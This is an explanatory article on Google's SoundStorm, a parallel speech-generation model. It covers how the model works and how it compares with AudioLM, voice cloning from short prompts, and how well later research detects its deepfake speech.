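# Google's SoundStorm (2023): parallel speech generation, voice cloning and an unreleased model

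## What is SoundStorm, and what did it take from SoundStream and AudioLM?

SoundStorm is a machine-learning model from Google Research that generates audio, mainly speech. It outputs a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of codes, and a separate program turns them into a waveform. Earlier models of the same family produced their tokens one at a time, but SoundStorm predicts many in each pass, which made it about a hundred times faster in Google's measurements. It can speak a written dialogue in voices copied from a short recording when it is combined with a model that takes text as input.

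Zalán Borsos, Matt Sharifi, Damien Vincent, Eugene Kharitonov, Neil Zeghidour and Marco Tagliasacchi built SoundStorm. Their paper, *SoundStorm*, published on 16 May 2023, presents the model as a faster replacement for one part of an existing system. Borsos and Tagliasacchi (2023) gave a plainer account, also titled *SoundStorm*, on Google's research blog on 22 June.

The existing system was AudioLM, which was built on SoundStream. *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024) describes SoundStorm as an extension of both projects. All six SoundStorm authors had co-written the AudioLM paper, and two of them, Zeghidour and Tagliasacchi, had also co-written the SoundStream paper.

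SoundStream is a codec, a program that converts sound into tokens and tokens back into sound. SoundStorm generates tokens, which a codec must then convert into sound. The similar names cause some confusion, and *Towards audio language modeling* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly calls SoundStorm "an improved version of SoundStream".

### How SoundStream turns sound into tokens

Engineers designed the compression rules by hand for Opus, an older codec that carries the audio of many video calls. A neural audio codec learns its rules through training. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural codec built to send speech and music over a network using as few bits as possible. In the paper's listening tests, it sounded better at 3,000 bits a second than Opus did at 12,000.

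SoundStream has three parts. An encoder converts the waveform into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 320 audio samples. At 16,000 samples a second, that gives 50 vectors, or frames, per second, each covering 20 milliseconds. A quantizer then replaces each vector with codes from a finite list, and a decoder rebuilds a waveform from the codes. The researchers trained all three parts together. One term in the training objective rewarded a close match to the original audio. The other penalised SoundStream when additional networks, trained at the same time, could tell decoded audio from the original.

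The quantizer is the part of the codec that matters most for SoundStorm. The simplest kind keeps one list of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces each incoming vector with the nearest entry. As quality goes up, the codebook quickly becomes too large to be practical. Zeghidour and colleagues give the example of a codec running at 6,000 bits a second with 75 frames a second. Each frame gets 80 bits, so the codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries, far more than any computer could store.

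SoundStream was the first neural audio codec to use residual vector quantization (RVQ), which codes each frame in several levels. The first level picks a rough match, and each later level codes the error left by the levels before it. The idea dates from the 1980s, as Volhejn (2025) notes in *Neural audio codecs*.

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, 6.83, instead of a vector, and there are three levels with four codes each.

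| Level | Value to code | Codebook | Nearest code | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.83 | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 8 | −1.17 |
| 2 | −1.17 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.07 |

The codec stores only the positions of the chosen codes (third, first and fourth), which are the tokens. To decode them, it adds the codes and gets 8 − 1.5 + 0.4 = 6.9, which is close to 6.83. The three codebooks hold 12 numbers in total but can express 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different values, which would take 64 entries in a single codebook.

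In SoundStorm's main experiments the codec produced 50 frames a second and coded each in 12 levels, with 1,024 codes per level. Picking one code out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the stream runs at 50 × 12 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second, or 600 tokens a second. The codebooks together hold 12,288 vectors, and the number of possible combinations for a single frame is 2¹²⁰. (These settings come from AudioLM. The 2021 paper worked with 24,000 samples and 75 frames a second.)

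Some levels matter more than others. In the table above, dropping level 3 loses only 0.4, while dropping level 1 ruins the reconstruction. Real audio behaves in much the same way. The key intuition, according to Borsos and Tagliasacchi, is that reconstruction quality rises as the number of levels goes from 1 to the maximum. Zeghidour and colleagues had reinforced this ordering by training on only the first few levels of each example, choosing how many at random, so that the decoder had to work with any number. They wanted a call to be able to drop to a lower bitrate on a poor connection, but the method also produces a sequence sorted from coarse to fine, which is useful for a generative model.

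SoundStream's decoder accepts any valid sequence of tokens, so a model can supply new ones and the decoder will turn them into speech that nobody ever spoke. *SpectroStream* (2025), which introduces a later codec, lists speech, general audio and polyphonic music among the things researchers have generated from SoundStream's tokens.

### Why AudioLM needed a second kind of token

*AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) treats audio generation as language modelling. A text model learns to predict the next word or word fragment from those before it, and AudioLM does the same with audio tokens. Generating each token from the earlier ones is called autoregressive generation.

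When the researchers trained a model only on codec tokens and gave it four seconds of speech to continue, it kept the speaker's voice and the acoustics of the recording, but the words were often babble. Borsos and Zeghidour (2022), in *AudioLM*, Google's blog post on the system, explain that a written sentence has a few dozen characters while its waveform has hundreds of thousands of values. The same sentence can also sound countless different ways, depending on who says it, how and where. A model that must track all of that detail easily fails to produce coherent sentences.

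AudioLM called the codec's tokens acoustic tokens and added much coarser ones, called semantic tokens. The semantic tokens come from w2v-BERT, a speech-understanding network trained without transcripts, partly by predicting hidden stretches of speech. AudioLM took the network's activations at one middle layer, sorted them into 1,024 clusters and used the cluster number as the token. There are 25 semantic tokens a second at 10 bits each, or 250 bits a second.

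The team then measured what each kind of token preserves. The first test measured how well the tokens distinguish speech sounds. For example, it might compare two recordings of "bit" and one of "bet". The error rate is the share of cases in which the first "bit" is closer to the "bet" than to the other "bit", so guessing would give 50%. The error rate was 6.7% for semantic tokens and 22.4% for acoustic tokens at 2,000 bits a second. For the second test, the team trained a decoder to rebuild the audio from each kind of token and computed a score for how similar the result would sound to the original. Acoustic tokens did better on this test, scoring 3.3 compared with 1.1 for semantic tokens.

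The acoustic tokens had eight times as many bits as the semantic tokens, which might have explained the differences, so the researchers also tested both at 6,000 bits a second. The semantic tokens' reconstruction score rose only to 1.4, against 3.9 for the acoustic tokens. Speech-sound comparisons using acoustic tokens were still wrong 17.8% of the time, against 5.6% for semantic tokens. Both gaps remain at equal bitrates because the two kinds of token hold different information.

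A second experiment showed that the speaker's voice is mostly in the acoustic tokens. The team kept the semantic tokens of real recordings, threw the acoustic tokens away and had AudioLM generate new ones. The words stayed largely the same, with speech-recognition software making word errors at a rate of 6.0%, against 2.5% for the original recordings. But a classifier trained on 291 speakers recognised the original speaker only 3.2% of the time. To the researchers' ears, rhythm and intonation changed little. Volhejn later tried this with Mimi, a newer codec from the research lab Kyutai, and heard a completely different voice saying the same thing.

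Borsos and colleagues conclude in the AudioLM paper that the semantic tokens capture the content "fully". That seems a little strong, and "mostly" is safer, because the error rate more than doubles, although some of the extra errors come from background noise that the model adds.

The term "semantic" also overstates what these tokens encode. Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues point out in *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) that they are better described as phonetic units, because they encode speech sounds and typically carry no meaning. They also consider the division into semantic and acoustic tokens too crude for current codecs, some of which hold both kinds of information. Mimi's developers, for example, trained its first level to encode the kind of information found in semantic tokens. The division still holds in SoundStorm, because separate networks produce the two kinds of token.

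### AudioLM's three stages, and the two that SoundStorm replaced

AudioLM generates speech by running three models in sequence, each with about 300 million parameters. All three are Transformers, the type of network used in text chatbots.

The semantic stage runs first and produces at most 750 semantic tokens for 30 seconds of speech. These tokens determine the words and much of the rhythm.

Next, the coarse acoustic stage generates the first 4 of SoundStream's 12 levels from the semantic tokens. That is 200 tokens a second, or 6,000 for the 30 seconds. This stage adds the speaker's voice and the recording conditions.

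The fine acoustic stage adds the remaining 8 levels, another 12,000 tokens, to remove compression artefacts still audible after the coarse stage. This raises the bitrate from 2,000 to 6,000 bits a second. The stage uses only the coarse tokens, not the semantic ones, on the assumption that the coarse tokens already determine the fine detail around them. SoundStream's decoder then turns the coarse and fine tokens into sound.

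SoundStorm replaces AudioLM's coarse and fine stages with a single model of 350 million parameters. It keeps the semantic stage but changes the interface slightly. AudioLM removed immediate repetitions among the semantic tokens, but SoundStorm needs a semantic token for every codec frame, so it keeps the repetitions and uses each token twice to get from 25 a second to 50.

SoundStorm therefore receives words that have already been chosen, as a sequence of speech sounds, and determines how they should sound in a particular voice and room. This also makes it portable, and Borsos and colleagues describe it as a drop-in replacement for the acoustic part of any system that uses this kind of token, including MusicLM, Google's music generator.

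AudioLM could continue a recording but took no text as input, so users couldn't specify the words it spoke. In February 2023, Kharitonov, Vincent and colleagues addressed this in *Speak, Read and Prompt* with SPEAR-TTS, a text-to-speech system in which one model translates text into semantic tokens ("reading") and another translates those into acoustic tokens ("speaking").

### The cost of long sequences

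At 50 frames per second and 12 tokens per frame, thirty seconds of speech comes to 18,000 acoustic tokens. A Transformer handles a single sequence, so AudioLM flattened the levels into one, with all the tokens for one frame followed by all those for the next. This undoes part of the codec's compression, because the encoder reduces 320 samples to one frame and the flattening turns each frame back into 12 items.

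Long sequences are slow to generate for two reasons. First, an autoregressive model needs a separate step for each token, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish. Second, a Transformer uses self-attention to relate each token to the others in the sequence, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. The 18,000 acoustic tokens are 24 times as many as the 750 semantic tokens for the same half-minute, so processing them as one sequence would take 576 times as many comparisons.

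Higher-quality audio makes the problem worse because it needs more bits per frame. Those bits can come from more levels, which lengthen the sequence, or from bigger codebooks, whose size grows exponentially with the number of bits and runs into the memory limit that RVQ was meant to avoid. The SoundStorm paper treats this trade-off between quality and running time as one of the central difficulties of audio generation.

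AudioLM's fine stage cut the audio into three-second chunks and processed them in batches, so the 18,000 tokens never formed a single chain. Thirty seconds of audio makes ten chunks of 1,200 fine tokens each, and if the hardware can process all ten together, the fine stage needs 1,200 successive steps instead of 12,000. AudioLM still had to generate the 6,000 coarse tokens one at a time. Generating even these in one pass took too much computation, so in the SoundStorm paper's comparison, AudioLM produced long recordings in 10-second pieces, each starting from the last three seconds of the previous piece. This keeps the sequences short, but the model can use only three seconds of the earlier audio when generating each piece.

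AudioLM could split its fine stage into chunks and process them in parallel because fine tokens depend mainly on nearby coarse tokens and hardly at all on distant fine tokens. Within each chunk, it still generated one token at a time. Borsos and colleagues thought that using the tokens' layered structure was the most promising way to make generation more efficient still, and they designed SoundStorm's network and decoding method around it.

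## How does SoundStorm generate audio in parallel, and what did that gain?

### One position per frame

SoundStorm gives each frame a single position, whereas AudioLM placed a frame's tokens one after another. It adds together 13 embeddings (each a learned list of 1,024 numbers), one for each of the frame's 12 acoustic tokens and one for its semantic token. A placeholder called a mask stands in for any acoustic token that has not been generated yet.

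Thirty seconds of speech then takes up 1,500 positions instead of 18,000, so self-attention makes 144 times fewer comparisons. A codec with more levels would not lengthen the sequence. Borsos and colleagues say the design can handle audio lasting minutes.

The summed embeddings go into a 12-layer Conformer, which is a Transformer with added convolution layers. The convolutions pick up patterns among neighbouring frames, while self-attention relates distant ones. Attention runs in both directions, so the prediction for a frame can depend on later frames as well as earlier ones, unlike in an autoregressive model. The network has 12 output layers, called heads, one for each level of the codec. Each head gives a probability for each of the 1,024 codes at its level.

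AudioGen, a 2022 model for sound effects, had already summed embeddings. It then predicted all the levels of a frame at once, which its developers found worse than using a codec with a single level. VALL-E, Microsoft's text-to-speech model of January 2023, generated the first level one token at a time and then filled each finer level in a single pass. SoundStorm treats the finer levels the same way, but it also fills the first level in parallel, using a method from image generation.

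### The method borrowed from MaskGIT

*MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an image generator that works on a grid of tokens. Earlier models of this kind produced the grid line by line, which took 256 steps for a small image. MaskGIT starts with every token masked and predicts all of them at once. For each position, it samples a token from the predicted probabilities and uses that token's probability as a confidence score. It keeps the tokens with the highest scores, masks the others again and repeats, completing the image in eight passes.

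The model could in principle fill the whole grid in one pass, but it would draw each token separately, with nothing to make the tokens fit together. For example, if a speaker could plausibly end a word on either a rising or a falling pitch, separate draws might produce a word that starts to rise and then falls. If the model fixes a few tokens first, it can base its later predictions on them.

The number of tokens the model keeps on each pass follows a cosine curve, with few at the start and many at the end. The model has little context early on, so it only has to get a few easy tokens right. Chang and colleagues tried several other curves, including a straight line, and the cosine worked best.

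### Training

SoundStorm's training imitates this process, one codec level at a time. For each example, the procedure makes a few random choices. Take a ten-second clip, which has 500 frames:

1. It draws a point in the clip, say frame 150, and leaves everything before it visible. This part acts as a voice prompt, and the network learns to continue from it.
2. It draws one of the 12 levels, each equally likely. Say it is level 3.
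3. It draws an angle *u* between 0 and π/2 and masks each level-3 token after the prompt with probability cos *u*. If *u* is 0.8, the probability is about 0.7, which masks some 245 of the 350 tokens.
4. It masks all tokens after the prompt at levels 4 to 12, another 3,150.

The network then predicts the missing tokens, but the loss (the penalty for giving the right code a low probability) counts only the 245 masked tokens at level 3. The semantic tokens and levels 1 and 2 stay visible. This matches the conditions during generation, when the coarser levels are finished, the current one is partly filled and the finer ones are empty. The loss excludes levels 4 to 12 because the network will only have to predict them once level 3 is complete.

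The cosine rule favours heavy masking. It hides about 64% (2/π) of the chosen level on average, and more than half of it in two draws out of three. This prepares the network for the start of generation, when everything is missing.

Borsos and colleagues trained SoundStorm on LibriLight, a collection of 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings. They made ten passes through the collection, using excerpts of up to 30 seconds.

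### Eighteen thousand tokens in 27 passes

SoundStorm starts generating speech from the semantic tokens and any voice prompt, with every other position masked. It fills level 1 in 16 passes, keeping the most confident predictions each time. For a 30-second clip without a prompt, a cosine schedule fixes about 7 of the 1,500 tokens on the first pass. About 440 are in place after eight passes, and the last pass fills the remaining 150 or so. In a small change from MaskGIT, SoundStorm takes the most probable code at each position on that last pass instead of drawing at random. The researchers found that this sounded better.

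SoundStorm then fills levels 2 to 12 in one pass each, again choosing the most probable code at every position. With the 16 passes for level 1, it generates 18,000 tokens in 27 passes. AudioLM needed 6,000 successive steps for its coarse tokens alone.

One pass is enough for a finer level because fine tokens hardly depend on one another once the coarser levels are known, so choosing them separately does little harm. AudioLM could split up its fine stage for the same reason. The SoundStorm team tested this assumption by giving levels 2 to 12 more passes and found no statistically significant gain in estimated quality. They suspect that it holds less well outside speech, where the semantic tokens and the first level would miss more of what matters.

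Level 1 needs its 16 passes. Using 16 passes there, rather than one pass at every level, raised the estimated quality score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and more passes brought no further improvement. Borsos and colleagues describe the flaws of the one-pass version as clearly audible.

### Speed

On a single TPU-v4, one of Google's machine-learning chips, SoundStorm took 0.5 seconds to generate the acoustic tokens for 30 seconds of audio. AudioLM's two acoustic stages took about a hundred times as long, which implies roughly 50 seconds, slower than playback. SoundStorm cut the number of successive steps by an even larger factor, but each of its passes processes the whole clip, whereas an autoregressive step adds only one token.

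The complete system took 2 seconds, including 1.4 seconds to generate the semantic tokens and 0.1 seconds to run the codec's decoder. Semantic token generation, which SoundStorm left autoregressive, therefore became the slowest step.

### Comparison with AudioLM

Borsos and colleagues tested whether the speed cost anything in quality. They took real recordings from LibriSpeech, another collection of read audiobooks, extracted the semantic tokens and had both systems generate new acoustic tokens from them. In one version of the test, each system also received the first three seconds of the recording as a voice prompt. Both used the same codec. The results for the longest clips, of 20 to 30 seconds, were as follows:

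| Measure | Real speech passed through the codec | AudioLM | SoundStorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, with voice prompt | 2.20% | 3.75% | 3.36% |
| Word error rate, without prompt | 2.20% | 4.79% | 3.33% |
| Acoustic consistency, with voice prompt | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Estimated quality, with voice prompt | 3.99 | 4.10 | 4.15 |

SoundStorm had a lower word error rate than AudioLM at every clip length, with or without a prompt. With a prompt, its rate on clips of 10 to 20 seconds was 2.43%, against AudioLM's 3.40%, and its lead was smallest on the longest clips.

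These rates are hard to compare with other papers' results because SoundStorm needs semantic tokens with their repetitions left in. The repetitions show how long each speech sound lasts, which most systems have to work out. *Generative Pre-trained Speech Language Model with Efficient Hierarchical Transformer* (2024) leaves SoundStorm out of its comparison for this reason, arguing that the duplicates make acoustic generation easier. This doesn't affect the comparison with AudioLM, since Borsos and colleagues gave it the same repeated tokens. But both systems worked from the semantic tokens of real speech, so the test didn't measure errors that arise when a model has to generate those tokens too.

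To measure acoustic consistency, the team trained a separate network to recognise whether two short clips come from the same recording, then used it to compare the prompt with each later three-second stretch of generated audio. SoundStorm's scores stayed close to those of real speech, while AudioLM's drifted away over time. Part of that drift may come from the joins between AudioLM's 10-second pieces. Both systems scored 0.96 on clips under 10 seconds, which needed no joins, but drift also has less time to build up in a short clip, so this doesn't settle the cause. Either way, generating 30 seconds at once is a real advantage for SoundStorm.

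The evidence on sound quality is weaker because no listeners rated SoundStorm for the paper. The scores come from a model that estimates the rating people would give. In earlier listening tests, people could not tell AudioLM's output from real speech, so Borsos and colleagues argue that if SoundStorm matches AudioLM's estimated score, it should match real speech too.

In the table, the estimator scored both systems above real speech passed through the same codec, so it was measuring something other than closeness to a real recording, perhaps a lack of background noise. *Kinetic-Optimal Scheduling with Moment Correction for Metric-Induced Discrete Flow Matching* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different estimator, which gave the generated English speech 3.65, the original recordings 3.53 and the codec's reconstructions 3.41.

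Human ratings came later, from a group in Seoul. In *Efficient Parallel Audio Generation using Group Masked Language Modeling*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained their own SoundStorm and asked 17 people to rate how natural it sounded. With 27 passes it scored 3.83, against 4.55 for real speech, a gap that the original estimates did not show. With one pass per level it fell to 3.24, a larger drop than the 0.1 to 0.2 points in Google's ablation. The Seoul group trained its copy on LibriTTS, a much smaller collection than LibriLight, so Google's model may well have sounded better. Still, these ratings are better evidence of how the method sounds to people than the estimator's scores are.

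All the training and test audio was speech read aloud from books, so it provides little evidence of how SoundStorm handles spontaneous speech or noisy recordings.

### Fewer passes, and all levels at once

Jeong and colleagues wanted to reduce the 27 passes. They used a codec that splits each frame's vector into two halves and codes each half in two levels, which gives 4 tokens per frame instead of 12. Their model fills in the coarse tokens of both halves together over several passes, then all the fine tokens in one pass. Listeners rated its speech 4.06 with 6 passes in total, higher than the retrained SoundStorm with 27. With 27 passes it scored 4.49, almost as high as real speech, but with 2 it scored only 3.06. Because the new codec also made prediction easier by cutting the number of tokens to a third, it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the new decoding method.

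Other researchers have questioned whether to generate audio level by level at all. *MaskSR* (2024), which describes a system for cleaning up damaged recordings, reports that SoundStorm's scheme did not model the first level well in that task. *DualCodec* (2025), by contrast, describes a text-to-speech system that generates the first level autoregressively and the rest with SoundStorm's method. That method gave better audio than VALL-E's single passes but took longer.

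Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *OmniVoice* that SoundStorm's training scheme wastes most of each example because the loss counts masked tokens at only one level. With SoundStorm's 12 levels and cosine rule, only about 5% of the tokens count on average. OmniVoice, Xiaomi's text-to-speech model for more than 600 languages, masks tokens at random across all levels, so about half of them count. It also generates all levels together, in 32 passes. It still penalises the finer levels when choosing which tokens to keep, so coarse tokens tend to come first, but the order is not strict as it is in SoundStorm.

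Yang and colleagues tested both approaches on the same network. On a standard English test, generating all levels together in 32 passes gave a word error rate of 2.0%. Going level by level gave 4.0% with 32 passes and 3.4% with 66, although the estimated quality was slightly higher with 66. Their network worked directly from text, whereas SoundStorm starts from semantic tokens that already fix the speech sounds and their timing, so going level by level could add fewer errors in SoundStorm.

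### Masked decoding against its rivals

The main experiment by Yang and colleagues compared masked decoding with discrete flow matching, using the same network design and training data for both. Flow matching starts from random tokens instead of masks and gradually moves each one towards its final value, through values that represent similar sounds. It can change a token several times, whereas SoundStorm never revises a token it has kept. On a scale from −3 to 3, English listeners rated the masked decoding of MaskGCT, a later system in SoundStorm's line, 0.74 points below flow matching. A masked version with a different sampling rule and schedule trailed by 0.23 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. Much of the gap therefore came from how the masked model chose its tokens rather than from masking itself.

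Masked models have also caught up with the best autoregressive ones. *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026), from VUI Labs, names SoundStorm among the systems that showed parallel decoding could work. Luna-TTS keeps SoundStorm's summed embeddings and separate heads, but it starts from a pretrained text model, learns from a million hours of speech and fills all levels together in 32 passes. Its word error rate on the same English test was 1.49%, against 1.54% for Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the best autoregressive system in the comparison. On a harder test in four languages, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS was slightly ahead, averaging 4.17% against 4.32%. The two approaches are about equally accurate on these figures, though Luna-TTS had extra training that rewarded it for getting words right.

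The speed advantage of parallel generation has shrunk since 2023, when SoundStorm was a hundred times faster than AudioLM. Luna-TTS needs 0.041 seconds of computing for each second of speech at 32 passes, and the report lists 0.234 for Qwen3-TTS, an autoregressive model of the same size. That makes Luna-TTS about six times faster, though the two were measured on different set-ups.

Parallel decoding also has a drawback for live conversation. An autoregressive model can start playing a sentence before it has finished generating it. Luna-TTS can't, and neither can SoundStorm as designed, because the finest tokens of the first frame arrive only on the last pass. VUI Labs built a second version that generates 1.28-second blocks in order, with parallel decoding inside each block. On two Nvidia H20 chips, its first block was ready in 42 milliseconds. But the word error rate rose from 1.49% to 1.81%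 on the standard English test, and from 6.2% to 14.0% on a set of difficult English sentences with poor-quality voice prompts. The developers think this is probably because the block version can't correct an early mistake once it has finished a block, and sometimes stops at the wrong point.

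## How does SoundStorm clone voices in a dialogue, and can the result be detected?

### Why a few seconds of speech are enough

SoundStorm copies a voice by continuing a voice prompt, a short clip of the person speaking. Three seconds of speech becomes 1,800 acoustic tokens, which stay fixed while SoundStorm generates the rest, so every prediction depends on the prompt. The model doesn't need retraining for a new speaker.

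A short prompt is probably enough because of what the model learned in training. The training data, LibriLight, has more than 7,000 readers, according to Kharitonov and colleagues, and the voice, microphone and room rarely change within a recording. Training the model to continue these recordings therefore rewarded it for keeping the same voice. The prompt only has to narrow down which of the model's many possible voices to use, so it doesn't have to contain every sound the person can make.

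Experiments on AudioLM show how much the prompt contributes to voice cloning. When AudioLM generated speech from a recording's semantic tokens alone, a speaker classifier recognised the original speaker only 3.2% of the time, against 0.3% for guessing. Borsos and colleagues then gave AudioLM the first three seconds of a recording, including the acoustic tokens, and had it continue for seven more. The classifier identified the right speaker from those seven seconds 92.6% of the time, although AudioLM's training data included none of these speakers.

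For SoundStorm, the team used public speaker-verification software, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The software turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the similarity score is 1 if two lists point in exactly the same direction. Borsos and colleagues compared the prompt with the speech that followed it:

| Speech after the prompt | Clips of 4–10 s | 10–20 s | 20–30 s |
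|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech passed through the codec | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SoundStorm | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AudioLM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The top row is a practical ceiling, since even a real voice varies from moment to moment. SoundStorm closed more than half the gap between AudioLM and that ceiling. Kharitonov and colleagues report 0.56 for SPEAR-TTS and 0.58 for VALL-E on the same measure. SoundStorm was therefore in the same range as other systems from early 2023, though the test clips differed.

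This test may have been easier for SoundStorm because semantic tokens from the target speaker's real recordings already carried much of that person's rhythm and intonation. Borsos and colleagues also didn't test whether the copy would fool a voice-identification system or someone who knows the speaker.

### From a script to a conversation

The team built a model similar to SPEAR-TTS to turn a script into semantic tokens. They trained the whole system on conversations instead of audiobooks.

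Google's researchers collected about 100,000 hours of dialogue and cut it into about 12 million 30-second chunks. They don't name the source of the recordings or say whether the speakers had agreed to this use. Standard speech-recognition software transcribed the chunks, with a marker in the text wherever the speaker changes.

The team trained new versions of the other components on the same recordings. The semantic tokens came from a list of 4,096 instead of 1,024, and the new SoundStream codec worked at 24,000 samples a second instead of 16,000. The text-to-semantic model has 1.2 billion parameters. Its encoder, which reads the script, came from ByT5, a published text model, so the team only had to train the decoder, which outputs the semantic tokens.

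To generate a dialogue, the team recorded a short exchange between speakers who were not in the training data and wrote a script that continued it, with turn markers. The text-to-semantic model produced semantic tokens from the script and the recording, and SoundStorm then used those tokens and the recording to generate acoustic tokens. Both models presumably need the recording because each kind of token carries part of how a person speaks. Generating 30 seconds of dialogue took 2 seconds.

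The dialogue scripts on Google's blog contain filler words such as "uh", and Borsos and colleagues found that the generated speakers hesitated at those points, as people do. In one script, a speaker describes going down to breakfast and then realising it was the middle of the night, while the other interjects with "Uhhuh" and "Yeah".

King (2026), a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh, says in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that these dialogues sound impressive because the training data closely matched the task. King adds that users of such systems can control very little beyond the words, possibly the voices, and things like laughter through simple markup.

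The prompt voices belong to volunteers who donated speech samples and are acknowledged in the paper. Borsos and colleagues posted the resulting dialogues on a web page but published no error rates, similarity scores or listener ratings for them. The similarity scores above are for the audiobook model, so the description of the dialogues as high-quality and natural is the developers' own judgement.

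### The risks the developers named

Borsos and colleagues write that voice copying could be used maliciously to get past systems that identify people by voice or to impersonate someone. Kharitonov and colleagues had given the same two examples for SPEAR-TTS a few months earlier.

The SoundStorm paper also warns that the model's output may reflect biases in the training data, for instance in which accents and voices the data represents. The AudioLM paper warns more specifically that a continuation might not keep the speaker's accent or dialect if the training data contained little speech from people who share it. A voice-cloning system with this flaw would work better for some people than for others.

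In the blog post, the developers say prompting is a way to avoid unfair bias because the user can choose the voice. That only helps if prompting works about equally well for every accent, and they didn't break down their similarity scores by accent. They left a thorough analysis of the training data to future work.

### The detection classifier

The developers' main safeguard was a classifier that tells generated speech from real speech. They had built it for AudioLM, using the same network design as their speaker classifier. Its input is a spectrogram, which shows how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. They trained it on one-second crops, and for longer clips it averages its predictions over overlapping one-second windows.

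The team passed all the real speech through SoundStream before training, so the classifier had to find differences in the generated speech itself. A classifier that compared AudioLM's output with untouched recordings could look for traces of the codec instead. When the researchers tried this, accuracy quickly reached 100%. Kharitonov and colleagues point out that a detector relying on such superficial traces would also be easier to bypass.

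| Who or what judged | Speech tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AudioLM | 98.6% |
| Classifier | SoundStorm | 98.5% |
| Classifier | SPEAR-TTS | 82.5% |
| Human raters | AudioLM | 51.2% |

The human raters did no better than chance. Ten people judged 100 ten-second clips, giving 1,000 ratings. Half the clips were real speech passed through the codec. The other half were three seconds of real speech followed by seven seconds generated by AudioLM, and the raters knew to judge only the last seven seconds. They were right 51.2% of the time, and people guessing at random would do at least that well about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). The classifier could therefore pick up differences that people couldn't hear, at least in short clips of strangers reading aloud.

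The SPEAR-TTS result is the most informative of the four. Kharitonov and colleagues used the classifier trained on AudioLM's speech without retraining it on SPEAR-TTS's output, though they expected retraining to improve the result. The classifier made about twelve times as many errors as it had on AudioLM, even though the two systems came from overlapping teams and used the same kinds of token. They describe SPEAR-TTS's speech as "reliably detected", which is generous given that the classifier was wrong about one time in six.

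SoundStorm probably avoided this drop because it was closer to AudioLM. In the main experiments, both used the same codec, type of semantic token and training dataset.

### What 98.5% accuracy means in practice

Borsos and colleagues give the 98.5% figure in a single sentence, without the number of clips or separate error rates for real and generated speech. They report no test on the dialogues, which were generated with a different codec, semantic tokens and training data. Those differences could matter as much as those between SPEAR-TTS and AudioLM. They also report no tests on other recording conditions, such as phone calls or noisy rooms, or on other developers' generators.

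Even a detector that kept its accuracy everywhere could flag mostly real clips when fakes are rare. For illustration, if a platform checked a million clips, 1,000 of them fake, with a classifier that was right 98.5% of the time on both real and fake clips, it would catch 985 fakes and miss 15. It would also wrongly flag 1.5% of the 999,000 real clips, or 14,985, so only about 6% of the flagged clips would be fake.

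*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) makes the same point about video, where fakes may be rarer than one in a million. At one in a million, the classifier in this example would raise about 15,000 false alarms for each fake.

The same classifier would be much more useful to an investigator who already has reason to suspect the clips. If half of them were fake, 98.5% of its flags would be correct. Operators can also set a detector to flag fewer clips, which reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. King notes that every current detector will label some real speech as fake at any setting.

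*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) argues that developers should report how often a warning is correct when a stated proportion of the audio is fake. It adds that even perfect detection doesn't prevent fraud if the warning comes too late or the victim ignores it. In one case it describes, someone impersonated a Ferrari executive, and the recipient stopped the attempt by checking for knowledge the two should have shared, which didn't depend on how the voice sounded.

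### How newer detectors handle unfamiliar speech

The classifier's poor result on SPEAR-TTS was an early example of what King calls the hardest problem in the field, detecting speech generated by methods that were not in the training data.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports on detectors meant to protect voice logins. When set to miss fakes at the same rate as it flagged real speech, the best detector had an error rate of 0.83% (its equal error rate) on familiar generators. It did worse on eight newer systems absent from its training data, and the paper concludes that 0.83% is not a reliable guide to practical use.

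Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, tested several detectors on 12,000 clips from three recent generators. One of the generators, Dia2, produces dialogue, as SoundStorm's system does. Detectors that worked on one generator could fail on another. The researchers work for UncovAI, which sells its own detector, so they have an interest in showing that other detectors fall short. However, the pattern agrees with the other studies.

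Detectors do even worse on fakes from everyday use. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of audio, video and images that people shared or reported as deepfakes in 2024. Singh and colleagues cite a drop of about 50% in audio detectors' AUC on this collection, which left them little better than guessing. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy on the collection, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

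Unfamiliar real speech causes errors too. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a contest entry that scored perfectly in three of four categories. The fourth consisted of real speech that the system's developers had never had access to, and the system flagged 11.25% of it as fake. The developers suspect that a cautious rule they had added about sampling rates caused the errors, rather than the underlying networks. With the same error rate, the million clips in the example above would produce about 112,000 false alarms. Even if the detector caught every fake, fewer than 1% of the clips it flagged would be fake.

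The usual explanation is that detectors learn the quirks of particular generators or, as *TwinShift* (2025) describes it, memorise cues that disappear when the generation method changes. For systems like SoundStorm, the codec's traces are an obvious cue. *CodecFake* (2024) found that detectors trained on older synthetic speech did poorly on codec-based generators, and that training on real speech passed through a codec helped a great deal. The best detectors trained this way had equal error rates of about 0.5% on VALL-E's speech.

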